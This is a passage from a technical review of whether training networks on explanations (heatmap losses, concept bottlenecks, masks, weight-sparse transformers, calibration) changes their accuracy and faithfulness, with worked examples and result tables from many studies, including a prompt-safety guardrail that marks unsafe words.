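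Gradients cannot pass through the step that picks the top-scoring words, so L_comp and L_suff mainly adjust the classifier to fit the highlighted words rather than change which words are highlighted. This changes the model, but does not necessarily make it rely on better evidence.

### Planted shortcuts in pictures of clothing

Dembinsky and colleagues compared all four image losses in their clothing experiment. They pasted items from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes, onto CIFAR-10 photographs at random sizes, angles and positions, and trained networks to name the item. Each version of the task had one shortcut: a coloured square in the upper-left corner, the type of background, or a colour cast over the whole picture. The shortcut indicated the right class in 50, 80 or 95% of the 20,000 training pictures. The square resembles the markers in some photographs of skin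 lesions, and the colour cast resembles differences between scanners.

The team trained ResNet18, a convolutional network, from scratch and also fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer. They evaluated each network in four ways:

- accuracy on pictures where the shortcut was random;
- accuracy on the object alone minus accuracy on the shortcut alone, which measures what the network depends on;
- plausibility, measured as the share of attribution on the object, for six explanation methods;
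- faithfulness, measured by deleting pixels.

The faithfulness test deletes 5% of the pixels at a time, starting with the most highlighted, and then repeats this starting with the least highlighted. (For methods that score larger regions, it deletes one region at a time.) After each step it checks whether the network still gives its original label:

score = Σ_i (L_i − M_i) · ((n − i + 1)/n)³

M_i is 1 if the label stays the same after i steps of deleting pixels, starting with the most highlighted. L_i is 1 if it stays the same after i steps starting with the least highlighted. With 20 steps, the first step counts six times as much as the tenth. A heatmap scores well if deleting the most highlighted pixels changes the label early and deleting the least highlighted pixels does not.

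The table summarises the results for ResNet18.

| Loss | Accuracy with a random shortcut | Dependence on the object | Plausibility | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object-only | Up to 4.8 points higher on average | Clearest increase | Modest gains | Often lower |
| Object-removed | Rarely higher | Inconsistent | No consistent gain | No clear pattern |
| Outside penalty and alignment | At most 1.6 points higher on average | Small, inconsistent increases | Up to 14 points higher on average | Higher in some cases, mainly for gradient-based heatmaps |

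The object-only loss helped most with coloured squares and strongly predictive backgrounds. Blanking out everything except the object removes these shortcuts, so the network has to learn from the object. The gains were weaker with a colour cast, which also tints the object. None of the losses helped noticeably when the training pictures contained no shortcut. Several gains came with lower accuracy on pictures where the shortcut still worked, as expected if the network relies on it less.

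This result supports using human masks, but it only weakly supports training on explanations. The object-only loss, which is ordinary cross-entropy on an extra set of pictures, changed the network more than either heatmap loss did.

The heatmap losses used input gradients as the attribution during training, and plausibility rose most reliably for explanation methods that also use gradients. The gains were smaller and less consistent for occlusion, LIME and SHAP, which hide parts of the picture and measure how the output changes. If the network had stopped depending on the shortcut, these methods should have shown it too. This suggests that training partly changed the gradients without changing the network's behaviour, as in the example of the curved term.

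Faithfulness did not improve with the other measures. With backgrounds that were 95% predictive, the object-only loss made ResNet18 more accurate and more dependent on the object, but faithfulness fell for all six explanation methods. With 95% predictive squares and all four losses together, accuracy, dependence on the object and plausibility all rose, but faithfulness fell again. Dembinsky and colleagues think the heatmaps shifted towards the object more than the network's reliance did. An ordinary network's heatmap can also be very faithful because it highlights the square the network relies on. A drop in faithfulness is therefore a fault in the explanation, but the network may still have improved.

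### How far the clothing results reach

In 2022, Ying, Hase and Bansal proposed combining all four losses, a method they called VisFIS. According to Dembinsky and colleagues, the combination gave the largest gains in the original experiments, which tested models that answer questions about images after the distribution of answers had changed. In the clothing experiment, it helped with some of the squares, but it often did not keep the gains of the best single loss, and it considerably lowered accuracy on pictures where the shortcut still worked.

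A defender of VisFIS could argue that tuning the multipliers one at a time put the combination at a disadvantage. With five values for each, a full search would have covered 625 settings. Dembinsky and colleagues also used only one attribution method for training, although Ying and colleagues had found it slightly better than the alternatives.

Another possible objection is that the heatmap losses were too weak. Ross and colleagues got good results in their digit experiment with a penalty within about a factor of ten of the task loss. In the clothing experiment, the outside penalty was sometimes a hundred times smaller than the task loss, especially for the vision transformer, and the largest multiplier was 1. Dembinsky and colleagues answer that even small multipliers changed the heatmaps, and that the effect then levelled off. But that effect was on the heatmaps, so a stronger penalty might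 still have changed the network's behaviour.

The two experiments also used different penalties. Ross and colleagues penalised the size of the gradients inside the square, while the outside penalty depends only on each pixel's share of the total gradient. If the gradients add up to 2 on the object and 2 elsewhere, the outside penalty is 0.5. Raising the object's total to 6 halves the penalty, although the network is as sensitive to the background as before. Another difference is that the digit networks were small and fully connected. Either difference could explain why one penalty changed behaviour so much more than the other.

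However, the way the team chose multipliers favoured the losses. For the main results, they picked the multiplier with the highest accuracy on test pictures with a random shortcut, but a developer who does not know about a shortcut has no such pictures. The gain of 1.6 points is therefore probably optimistic for these penalties and multipliers.

The main figures come from ResNet18. The vision transformer showed the same general pattern, but it started out more accurate, so it had less room to improve. Real shortcuts are less clear-cut than planted ones, and there may be better targets than human masks. Dembinsky and colleagues cite work on detecting crack tips in materials, in which training on a target heatmap derived from the physical stress around the crack moderately improved performance.

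### Accuracy before and after in other transformers

Several teams have added explanation losses to transformers and compared accuracy with and without them.

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Enjoy the Salience*, scored the words of each text with TextRank instead of using human marks. TextRank is a keyword program that gives a word a high score if it occurs near other high-scoring words. Their loss, SaLoss, is Σ α · log(α/σ), where α is the share of the classifier's attention that a word receives and σ is its share of the keyword scores. The loss is zero when the two shares match for every word.

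Qiang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability-Aware Vision Transformer*, built IA-ViT, which uses the attention weights of its second, imitating component as the heatmap. The total loss is

L = β · L_task + (1 − β) · (L_imitate + L_attention)

L_imitate compares the outputs of the two components and L_attention compares their attention.

In *One For All*, Naouar, Vogt and colleagues trained a vision transformer to classify medical images. It divides each image into 196 patches, computes how much each patch contributes to each class, and sums these contributions to predict the label. One added loss trains the network to classify images with patches hidden. Another trains the contributions computed from the whole image to predict the network's output when patches are hidden.

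The table gives average results on the test sets. The UNIREX figures are for the version in which the classifier and the highlighter share most of their weights.

| Method | Test | Without explanation losses | With explanation losses | Did training target the explanation score? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaLoss | 5 text tasks (F1) | 80.0 | 79.4 | No |
| UNIREX | 5 text tasks (accuracy or F1) | 82.7 | 82.1 | Yes |
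| IA-ViT | 4 image tasks (accuracy) | 98.7 | 97.6 | No |
| One For All | 9 medical image tasks (accuracy) | 88.6 | 88.5 | Nearly |

The average drop in accuracy is small, and some of it is random variation. In one version of UNIREX, Chan and colleagues trained the highlighter as a separate network with no faithfulness loss, so the classifier was an ordinary one. Its accuracy on sentences from film reviews was 94.9%, compared with 93.8% for the ordinary classifier in the main comparison, so accuracy can differ by about one point without any explanation loss. One For All did better on three of the nine medical tasks, worse on five and the same on one. Its largest drop, from 91.0% to 88.5% on breast ultrasound, amounts to four of 156 test images.

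Accuracy fell more clearly with IA-ViT. It dropped on all four datasets, and the drop from 98.9% to 97.5% on CIFAR-10 more than doubled the errors. Most of the drop seems to come from the loss term that aligns the attention of the two components. When Qiang and colleagues removed that term, accuracy rose from 98.8% to 99.6% on pictures of cats and dogs, close to the ordinary transformer's 99.7%, and from 96.2% to 97.1% on celebrity faces, slightly above the ordinary transformer's 96.9%. But the explanations became worse by the team's tests, so accuracy and explanation conflicted with this design and multiplier.

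A model can also change more than its accuracy on familiar data shows. Chan and colleagues took classifiers trained on film reviews and tested them on reviews of businesses from Yelp and products from Amazon. Ordinary classifiers reached 92.5% and 91.1%, respectively. The shared UNIREX network reached 86.6% and 81.8%, although it had lost 0.1 points on film reviews. The Amazon results varied greatly between the three training runs, with a standard deviation of 7.6 points, so perhaps only some runs went badly. Still, accuracy on unfamiliar data fell, whereas supporters of explanation losses hope it will rise.

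One result for IA-ViT, however, suggests that training on explanations can change the model itself. On a task of predicting hair colour, the gap between how often the network predicted the target colour for men and for women fell from 12.95 to 9.81 percentage points, while accuracy fell from 96.9% to 96.6%. Qiang and colleagues take this as a sign that the network relied less on features related to gender. Unlike a better heatmap, this is a change in behaviour, so they could cite it in reply to the clothing experiment. But it is one comparison on one task, with no estimate of how much the results vary between runs.

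### When the explanation score is the training target

A better explanation score is weak evidence of better explanations if the network was trained on that score. In *IvRA*, Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour (2024) trained a set of weights that combine a language model's attention into one score per word. They used separate losses for comprehensiveness, sufficiency, consistency between similar texts, and how well a second model could learn to predict the first model's answers from its explanations. On film reviews, comprehensiveness rose from 0.115 for the ordinary attention weights to 0.323, and sufficiency, where lower is better, fell from 0.130 to 0.040. Each improved score comes from a model trained for that score, so the experiment shows that training can improve these scores, but not that it produces better explanations in a broader sense.

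In a more revealing test, Chan and colleagues trained their film-review classifier with the same faithfulness losses but replaced the highlights with random ones. The table compares this classifier with an ordinary one, whose explanations came from integrated gradients, a method that averages the input gradients over several steps between a blank text and the real one.

| Classifier | Highlights | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Accuracy |
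|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Integrated gradients | 0.119 | 0.258 | 93.8% |
| Trained for faithfulness | Random words | 0.171 | 0.327 | 94.1% |
| Trained for faithfulness | Words that people did *not* mark | 0.242 | 0.357 | 93.5% |
| Trained for faithfulness | Words that people marked | 0.232 | 0.249 | 93.8% |
| Trained for faithfulness | Integrated gradients | 0.292 | 0.171 | 93.0% |

Random highlights scored higher on comprehensiveness for the trained classifier than a real explanation did for the ordinary classifier. The trained classifier may have learned to lose confidence whenever words were missing. Sufficiency got worse, so one could still identify the bad highlights by checking both scores. Training the shared network on comprehensiveness alone had a similar effect. It produced the best comprehensiveness in that comparison (0.350) but worse sufficiency (0.310) than the ordinary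 classifier.

The ordinary classifier's explanations were also weaker than they needed to be, because Chan and colleagues saved computation by using only three steps of integrated gradients. With 50 steps and no explanation training, comprehensiveness was 0.265 and sufficiency (where lower is better) was 0.199, compared with 0.302 and 0.113 for the shared UNIREX network. Most of the apparent gain in comprehensiveness therefore disappears when the ordinary classifier is explained more carefully. The UNIREX network still had better sufficiency and produced its highlights about 100 times faster.

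Plausibility is even easier to train. When only 0.5% of the training sentences (about 35) had human marks, UNIREX's highlights scored about 0.75 out of 1 for agreement with human marks, compared with about 0.83 when every sentence had them. But plausible highlights may not fit the model's label. One comparison method, also trained on human marks, highlighted "bad" and "ridiculous" in a sentence that called a film bad beyond belief, yet labelled the sentence positive. Five people who saw 50 sentences with this method's highlights guessed the model's label correctly 41% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. With highlights from the two-network version of UNIREX, they were right 84% of the time.

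One For All is a mixed case. Naouar and colleagues evaluated it by adding and removing patches in order of importance, which closely resembles its training task of predicting outputs with patches hidden. It is therefore unsurprising that it beat plain gradients and attention weights on all nine datasets. A possible defence against the 2026 results is that its heatmap consists of the same numbers that add up to the label, so training cannot change the heatmap without changing those numbers. This is an advantage over a separate heatmap. However, attention mixes information between patches, so a patch's contribution may reflect something elsewhere in the image. The loss on hidden patches discourages this but does not rule it out, and Naouar and colleagues did not test the network on shortcuts.

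The evidence for SaLoss is better on this question because Chrysostomou and Aletras trained it to match keyword scores but tested it by deleting words in order of importance until the label changed. In a reading task, with words ranked by attention, the ordinary classifier changed its label after 40% of the words were deleted, and the SaLoss classifier after 19%. SaLoss needed fewer deletions in 19 of 20 comparisons, including ones with gradient-based explanations, which the loss did not directly train.

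But the main results give no figure for deleting random words from texts given to the SaLoss classifiers, so these classifiers may simply change their labels more easily when any words are missing. A second test avoids this problem by training new classifiers on only the most highlighted 10 or 20% of the words. Highlights from SaLoss gave a higher F1 score on two of the five tasks (0.87 compared with 0.83, and 0.53 compared with 0.48) and similar scores on the others. The words highlighted by SaLoss were therefore sometimes more informative about the correct label, but this does not show that the original classifier relied on them.

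### A safety filter trained to mark unsafe words

The strongest case that the goals reinforce each other comes from a filter that checks users' prompts before they reach a chatbot. In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, Islam and Surdeanu (2026) trained a transformer with two heads. One labels the whole prompt safe or unsafe, and the other marks the words that justify the label. They balanced the two losses with Kendall and colleagues' learned multipliers.

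The word labels came from a larger model, GPT-4o-mini. The team asked it why a prompt was safe and, separately, why the same prompt was unsafe, each time asking which words were responsible. They kept only the words named in both answers, and only if GPT-4o-mini rejected the false premise and agreed with the true one.

They trained on each of three datasets and tested on all three. They also trained separate networks, some that only classified prompts and others that only marked words. The table gives average F1 scores for unsafe prompts and unsafe words.

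| Network | Prompts, same dataset | Prompts, other datasets | Words, same dataset | Words, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86 million weights, separate | 83.7 | 68.2 | 56.6 | 53.1 |
| 86 million weights, joint | 80.7 | 71.0 | 70.2 | 55.5 |
| 304 million weights, separate | 83.0 | 70.1 | 61.8 | 57.6 |
| 304 million weights, joint | 84.6 | 73.0 | 73.8 | 59.9 |

On these averages, the larger joint network did better than the separate ones on both tasks, which meets the definition of reinforcement. The smaller joint network was worse at classifying prompts from the dataset it had trained on, mostly because of an 8-point drop on one dataset, ToxicChat. This fits the idea that limited capacity makes goals compete, as in Ruchte and Grabocka's experiments with overlapping objects. Classification of prompts from other datasets improved in 11 of 12 comparisons, the kind of gain supporters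 of joint training predict.

The joint networks had another advantage, though, because their loss gave extra weight to difficult prompts and words that follow the usual pattern in the training data. When Islam and Surdeanu trained joint networks without this weighting, the larger network's average on prompts from other datasets fell from 73.0 to 71.0, less than one point above the separate classifier. Its average on prompts from the same dataset stayed at about 85. Across both network sizes, joint training then did better in only six of the 12 comparisons on other datasets. These figures appear to come from single training runs.

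The gain may also have little to do with explanations as such. The word labels contain information from GPT-4o-mini, a much larger model, that the separate classifiers never received. Other equally informative labels from GPT-4o-mini might have helped just as much. Similarly, in the clothing experiment, human masks were most useful as a source of extra training pictures. Islam and Surdeanu could reply that their loss trains the shared layers to recognise unsafe words in context, rather than constraining a heatmap. These layers also produce the prompt label, so the network has to change.

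To test faithfulness, the researchers masked the words that the filter had marked as unsafe with the most confidence. In the smaller network trained and tested on the AEGIS2.0 dataset, masking one word lowered the F1 score for prompts from 86.5 to 66.7, and masking three lowered it to 40.4. The filter was not trained on this test, but the results still cannot establish that its explanations are faithful. If "kill" is masked in "How to kill someone?", the remaining prompt is no longer clearly unsafe, and any good classifier should change its answer. The F1 score still treated the masked prompt as unsafe, so it counted that change as an error. A fairer test would also mask the same number of other words for comparison, and check whether masking the words this filter marked lowers a separately trained classifier's score just as much.

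## Does making predictions pass through an interpretable part cost accuracy?

A heatmap can change while the label stays the same, because the network does not use the heatmap to compute the label. Some designs rule this out by making the explanation a step in the computation. The network first produces something people can interpret, such as scores for named features or a partly hidden picture, and then computes the label from that alone. This gives the network less information for choosing the label, which could lower accuracy.

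### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model predicts named concepts from the input and then predicts the label from those concepts. For an ultrasound scan, the concepts might be "irregular edge" and "taller than wide", each with a score between 0 and 1. A simple classifier, often a linear one, turns the scores into "benign" or "malignant". A doctor can see which concepts led to the label, correct a wrong score and check whether the label changes.

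Zhang, Barry and Brandao (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability*, describe three ways to train such a model. In independent training, the concept predictor learns from images with human concept labels, and the classifier learns separately from the human labels. The classifier then sees only zeros and ones during training but has to handle scores like 0.6 in use. In sequential training, the developer trains the concept predictor first, freezes it, and trains the classifier on its scores. Joint training updates both parts at once on

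L = L_label + λ · L_concept

where L_label is the cross-entropy on the label and L_concept is the cross-entropy on the concepts. With λ = 0, nothing ties the concept scores to their names, and the model is an ordinary black box.

According to Zhang and colleagues, joint training often gives the highest accuracy, but the concepts can drift from their intended meanings. Independent training keeps the concepts closest to those meanings but tends to be less accurate, and sequential training is a compromise between the two.

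### How the label leaks into the concepts

Joint training can raise accuracy through leakage, which is when the concept scores carry hidden information about the label. Suppose a model has to tell apart two equally common species of snake, and its only concept is "striped". Five in eight snakes of each species have stripes. The photographs are too blurred to show the stripes, but the shape of the head reveals the species.

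If the concept predictor learns only from concept labels, the best it can do is give every photograph a score of 0.625. Identical scores can't be used to tell the species apart, so the classifier can only guess and is right half the time.

In joint training, the label loss also changes the concept predictor. Suppose it moves the "striped" score to 0.61 for the first species and 0.64 for the second. The classifier can then compute 200 × (score − 0.625), which is −3 for the first species and +3 for the second, and give the right species a probability of 95%. Accuracy rises from 50% to 100%. The label loss falls from 0.69 to 0.05, while the concept loss rises by only 0.0005, so λ would have to be above about 1,300 for this leak to increase the total loss. A user would see "striped: 0.6" for both snakes and could not tell that the head shape determined the answer.

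Rounding each score to 0 or 1 would stop this leak, because both scores would become 1, but it would also hide the model's uncertainty about the stripes.

Sequential training removes the incentive to leak, but the scores can still carry information that has nothing to do with their names. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, found an extreme case in recent models that get their concept scores from a vision-language model, a network trained to match pictures with text. Many of these models compute the concept scores as W_c·f, where f is the list of numbers an image encoder produces for the picture and W_c is a matrix. A linear classifier W_f then produces the class scores:

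W_f · (W_c · f) = (W_f · W_c) · f = W · f

The two steps are equivalent to a single linear classifier on the image features. For example, the features might be u and v, and the concept scores u + v and u − v. The classifier can then recover u as half the sum of the scores and v as half their difference, whatever the concepts are called.

Tapli and colleagues replaced a bottleneck model's concepts with random strings of letters in one version and terms from Roman law in another. Both versions still reached more than 85% accuracy on ImageNet100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes. High accuracy is therefore not evidence that a bottleneck model uses the meaning of its concepts.

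The team added a nonlinear step to the part that computes the concepts to prevent the two layers from merging. They also trained the final classifier to imitate an ordinary classifier on the same image features, which narrowed the accuracy gap between them. The nonlinear step prevents the exact equivalence, but the snake example doesn't depend on linearity, so some leakage may remain. Their test with nonsense concepts is a useful control for any bottleneck model, because any accuracy that remains after the swap cannot come from the concepts' meaning.

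### Side channels around the concepts

Without leakage, a bottleneck model cannot be more accurate than its concepts allow. If blood flow around a lesion helps show whether the lesion is malignant, but no concept describes blood flow, the model cannot use that evidence. This is a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability for that set of concepts, although a better set could remove it.

Many developers instead add a side channel, a list of unnamed numbers that goes directly from the image to the classifier. This usually restores the accuracy, but the classifier may then rely on the side channel and ignore the concepts. Debot and Marra (2025) measured this reliance in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* by running each model twice, once normally and once with the side channel replaced by a value that does not depend on the image. Their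 score is the share of images that get the same label both times. They also added a loss that penalises differences between the two predictions, with a multiplier that lets the developer choose how much accuracy to give up.

Models trained only for accuracy scored low even when adding two handwritten digits, a task where the concepts identified the digits and so contained everything needed. With the added loss, models with a flexible classifier reached high accuracy on this task without using the side channel. Passing predictions through the concepts therefore barely reduced accuracy here, and the earlier models relied on the side channel because of how they were trained.

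Models with a linear classifier were either accurate and fully dependent on the side channel, or independent of it and very inaccurate. Debot and Marra explain this with a label that is positive when exactly one of two concepts is present. No weighted sum of the two concepts can express this rule. A side channel can help by supplying two extra numbers, one for "first but not second" and one for "second but not first", which the linear classifier can add. A model whose classifier is easy to read may therefore rely more on numbers that people cannot read. One model that used logical rules had the same difficulty at first, but it became almost perfectly accurate and interpretable after Debot and Marra changed how it learned its rules.

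In their other test, on 200,000 photographs of celebrities, the concepts were incomplete, so removing the side channel entirely did reduce accuracy. But much of the dependence on it was avoidable. When the task was to predict whether a person was young, the best linear model was 84.9% accurate without the added loss and 84.8% with it. Without the loss, many of the model's largest weights were on unnamed numbers, whereas with it the model relied mainly on concepts such as grey hair.

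*Stable Vision Concept Transformers for Medical Diagnosis* (Hu, Lai and colleagues, 2025) tests a vision transformer with a concept layer. The final classifier receives both the concept scores and, as a side channel, the transformer's own features. The table shows the model's accuracy on skin lesions, lung scans, blood cells and retinal scans.

| Model | Skin | Lung | Blood | Retina |
|---|---|---|---|---|
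| Ordinary vision transformer | 99.1% | 81.6% | 97.1% | 99.7% |
| Concepts only | 93.6% | 79.8% | 95.0% | 97.5% |
| Concepts and side channel | 99.0% | 80.6% | 96.2% | 99.1% |

The side channel recovered most of the lost accuracy, but this does not show that the concepts contributed to the labels. The concept scores are again W_c·f, so the classifier computes W₁·f + W₂·W_c·f = (W₁ + W₂·W_c)·f, which it could also compute from the features alone. Unlike accuracy, the score that Debot and Marra propose would measure how often the predicted label stays the same when the side channel is removed.

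Hu and colleagues also found that slightly changing a picture could change which concepts ranked highest. They reduced the problem by adding noise to the input and removing it with a second network. With this step, accuracy was within 0.3 percentage points of the ordinary transformer's on all four datasets.

### Confidence in the concepts

A bottleneck model can be wrong about a concept as well as the label. Developers can measure calibration for each concept separately, but good concept calibration does not rule out leakage. In the snake example, the scores of 0.61 and 0.64 fall into the same bin. The average score in that bin is 0.625 and five in eight of its snakes have stripes, so the ECE for the concept is zero.

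Earlier probabilistic concept bottlenecks represented each concept by a distribution of possible values instead of a single score. Zhang and colleagues use a simpler model. They train the concept predictor first, then learn a prototype for each class, which is a list of zeros and ones for the concepts that should be absent or present. The model picks the class whose prototype is closest to the concept scores and uses the distance as a measure of uncertainty. In one example with eight concepts, the mismatches are 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0, 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2, for a distance of 1.4. The user can see that the seventh concept, which should be absent but has a score of 0.5, contributes most to the uncertainty.

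The model then applies conformal prediction, listing every class whose prototype is within a distance chosen on separate data. An image far from all the prototypes gets an empty list, which warns the user. But the distance is a crude measure of doubt about concepts. A concept score of 0.5 adds 0.5 to the distance for every class, because it is equally far from 0 and 1. If all eight scores were 0.5, every class would be at a distance of 4, and the model would list either all the classes or none.

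Expert concept labels are expensive, and those from vision-language models are often wrong. *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) combines the two sources. Experts labelled the concepts in a small share of the images, and a Gaussian process for each concept extended these labels to other images. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts from similar known cases and becomes less certain when there are few of them. These Gaussian processes measured similarity using the vision-language model's internal representation of the images. With expert labels for only 1% of the images, the method's concept predictions were more accurate and better calibrated than those of models guided by a vision-language model alone, and its predictions of the final label were about as accurate.

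Their model also carries uncertainty about the concepts over to the label. It draws several possible concept scores, computes the label probabilities for each draw and averages them. Suppose a two-class softmax converts one concept score into the probability of "malignant". If the score is known to be 2, the probability is 88%. If the score is equally likely to be 0 or 4, its average is still 2, but the two probabilities are 50% and 98%, which average to 74%. Uncertainty and explanation support each other in this design because the same distribution describes the doubt about the concept and lowers the confidence in the label.

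Li and Huai (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, use a language model to suggest concepts and an object detector to find them in pictures. They accept a detection if the detector's confidence is above a threshold. They choose this threshold to guarantee that three average losses on new pictures stay below set limits. The losses measure whether the accepted concepts fit the class, cover its typical features and differ from one another. The guarantee is mathematically sound, but it does not limit how many concept labels are wrong, because all three losses fall as the model accepts more detections, even if many of them are false.

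### Masks that hide part of the input

Instead of naming concepts, a network can choose which parts of a picture to keep and classify only those. Formby, Wang and Smith (2026), in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, trained a network that assigns each pixel a value M between 0 and 1, together with a convolutional classifier. The classifier receives

masked picture = M · picture + (1 − M) · noise

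where the noise has the same average brightness and spread as the picture. The team added five losses with equal multipliers. Two are cross-entropies, for the masked and the whole picture. The other three push most pixels of the mask towards 0 or 1 in fixed proportions (sparsity), discourage abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels (smoothness), and keep the classifier's internal representations of the two pictures similar (consistency).

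They then left out one loss at a time on CIFAR-100. The insertion score in the table measures how quickly the classifier's confidence recovers as the original pixels replace pure noise in the order given by the mask, so a higher score is better.

| Losses | Accuracy, whole picture | Accuracy, masked picture | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropies only | 75.0% | 75.0% | 27.8 |
| All but sparsity | 74.9% | 74.9% | 27.4 |
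| All but smoothness | 74.6% | 67.3% | 58.9 |
| All but consistency | 73.0% | 65.3% | 59.2 |
| All but masked cross-entropy | 72.6% | 61.3% | 58.6 |
| All five | 73.8% | 67.2% | 61.1 |

The two networks without the sparsity loss were the most accurate, but their masks were almost uniformly white, so they kept the whole picture and explained nothing. Adding the sparsity loss to the other four lowered accuracy by 7.7 percentage points on masked pictures and 1.1 points on whole ones. The smoothness loss slightly improved the explanation and had little effect on masked accuracy, so only some of the explanation losses reduce accuracy.

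Accuracy fell less on larger pictures. On ImageNet, it went from 70.2% with an ordinary classifier to 68.0% with masked pictures, and on three kinds of medical scan it fell by 0.6 to 2.1 points. When the team pasted the ImageNet objects onto different backgrounds, the masked version scored 60.0% and the ordinary classifier 57.2%. Supporters of joint training expect this kind of gain when a shortcut stops working. Accuracy on whole pictures hardly improved (57.3%), so the benefit came from hiding the background and not from a better classifier.

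Formby and colleagues suggest running both versions and looking more closely when they disagree. If they agree, the visible pixels were enough for the label, though other pixels may also have influenced the prediction from the whole picture. The masked prediction also has a weakness similar to leakage, because the network that draws the mask sees the whole picture and could encode the class in the mask's shape, for example by leaving a different corner visible for each class. The sparsity loss can also be ineffective. On abdominal ultrasound scans, masks could largely satisfy it by hiding the black background, and they often kept the whole centre of the scan.

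*A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same masks for every input, so a mask's shape can't carry information about the input. Its model, XSEC, classifies files, websites and network traffic from lists of measurements, such as the number of links in a PDF. Each mask selects some of the measurements, and the model compares them with a learned prototype. There are ten prototypes per class, and the label depends only on how similar the input is to them.

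XSEC averaged 97.3% accuracy over five tasks, compared with 98.4% for a convolutional network and 96.5% for a transformer. Shreekumar and colleagues call the loss small, but on malicious PDFs XSEC's error rate was 1.05%, seven times the convolutional network's 0.15%. Rudin's argument that interpretability need not reduce accuracy applies best to structured data like these. Enlarging the model to 20 prototypes per class did close part of the gap, raising average accuracy to 97.9%, but it made the explanations less faithful, especially on the two network-traffic tasks.

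The model also depends on a balance between its explanation losses. One loss rewards masks that select few measurements, and another rewards values close to 0 or 1. A mask of all zeros fully satisfies both. A third loss penalizes masks that resemble one another. When the team removed it, the model collapsed to predicting a single class, and on the phishing task every mask became zero. When every mask is zero, the classifier receives the same input for every example. Formby and colleagues' masks failed in the opposite way, by keeping everything. In both cases, the explanation was useful only because several losses together ruled out trivial masks.

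### Transformers with few connections

Masks and concepts show what information a network uses, but not how it computes the label. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the computation itself readable. They trained small language models on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

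The team then tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a piece of text. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, meaning the smallest set of neurons and connections that could do the task with everything else frozen at its average value. The quotation-mark circuit had nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another indicates whether it is single or double. A later attention step uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text.

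At equal loss on ordinary code, circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in dense ones. For a model of fixed total size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. With the same number of nonzero weights, a larger model had both better predictions and smaller circuits. Greater capacity therefore eases the trade-off between capability and interpretability, as it did in Ruchte and Grabocka's experiments. However, sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and the team could not keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, lists both limits as unsolved.

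Small circuits are useful only if they describe what the full model does. In one test, Gao and colleagues deleted only the neurons in a circuit, and the model's performance on the task dropped sharply. In a more convincing test, they used a circuit to predict a mistake. The circuit for counting nested brackets averages a signal over the whole text, so a long list should dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. The full model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

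Later work raises doubts about other circuits. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) reproduced the main results on tasks in ordinary English, such as matching a pronoun to a name, but presented four lines of evidence that the circuits differ from the model's true computations. This can happen because the search method rewards any small set of neurons that does the task while the others are frozen at their average activations, even if the full model does the task differently. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that freezing neurons this way is an imperfect test of faithfulness.

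Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied single weights instead of searching for circuits. They set one weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and asked a language model to write a short rule for when the weight matters. They then tested the rule on new text. They counted the weight as explained if restoring it only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%. The rule also had to apply to at most half of the text.

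By this standard, they could explain 15% of the nonzero weights they sampled from OpenAI's sparse model. In a fairer comparison between two models with the same architecture and training text, the figures were 9.6% for the sparse model and 1.5% for the dense one. Sparse training makes individual weights easier to understand, but most of the nonzero ones remain unexplained. The rules also describe when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

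Because sparse models take so much compute, Gao and colleagues also tried using one to explain an existing dense model. They trained the sparse model alongside linear maps that translate between the two models' internal signals. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model's signals, the dense model became much more likely to output the other mark. This method leaves the dense model and its accuracy unchanged. But the predictions no longer pass through the interpretable model, so someone has to check that the explanation matches what the dense model does.

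## Do calibration and explanation quality help each other?

Many explanation methods hide part of an input and record how far the model's probability falls. The result depends on the model's confidence on both the original and the altered input. Suppose two networks label the same scan "malignant". Covering the lesion lowers the probability from 0.99 to 0.98 in an overconfident network and from 0.80 to 0.60 in a calibrated one. The lesion's score is 0.01 for the first network and 0.20 for the second, even though both may use the lesion in the same way.

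Ordinary temperature scaling would not fix this. With two classes, a temperature of 3.3 lowers the full scan's confidence from 0.99 to 0.80, but it also lowers the covered scan's from 0.98 to 0.76, so the lesion's score rises to just 0.04. Lowering the covered scan's confidence to 0.60 would take a temperature of 9.6. A network may well need the larger correction on covered scans, because its training data contained nothing like them.

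### Calibrating a finished model

Scafarto, Posocco and Bonnefoy (2022), in *Calibrate to Interpret*, tested whether calibration improves heatmaps. They calibrated five trained convolutional image classifiers, which lowered the ECE from 0.07–0.20 to 0.01–0.06. They then compared heatmaps from before and after calibration.

Calibration mainly improved explanations from two methods that hide parts of the image. RISE averages the model's scores over thousands of random masks, and Meaningful Perturbation searches for the smallest mask that lowers the score the most. After calibration, the model's confidence fell faster when the team deleted the pixels these methods ranked highest. Results for methods based on input gradients changed little.

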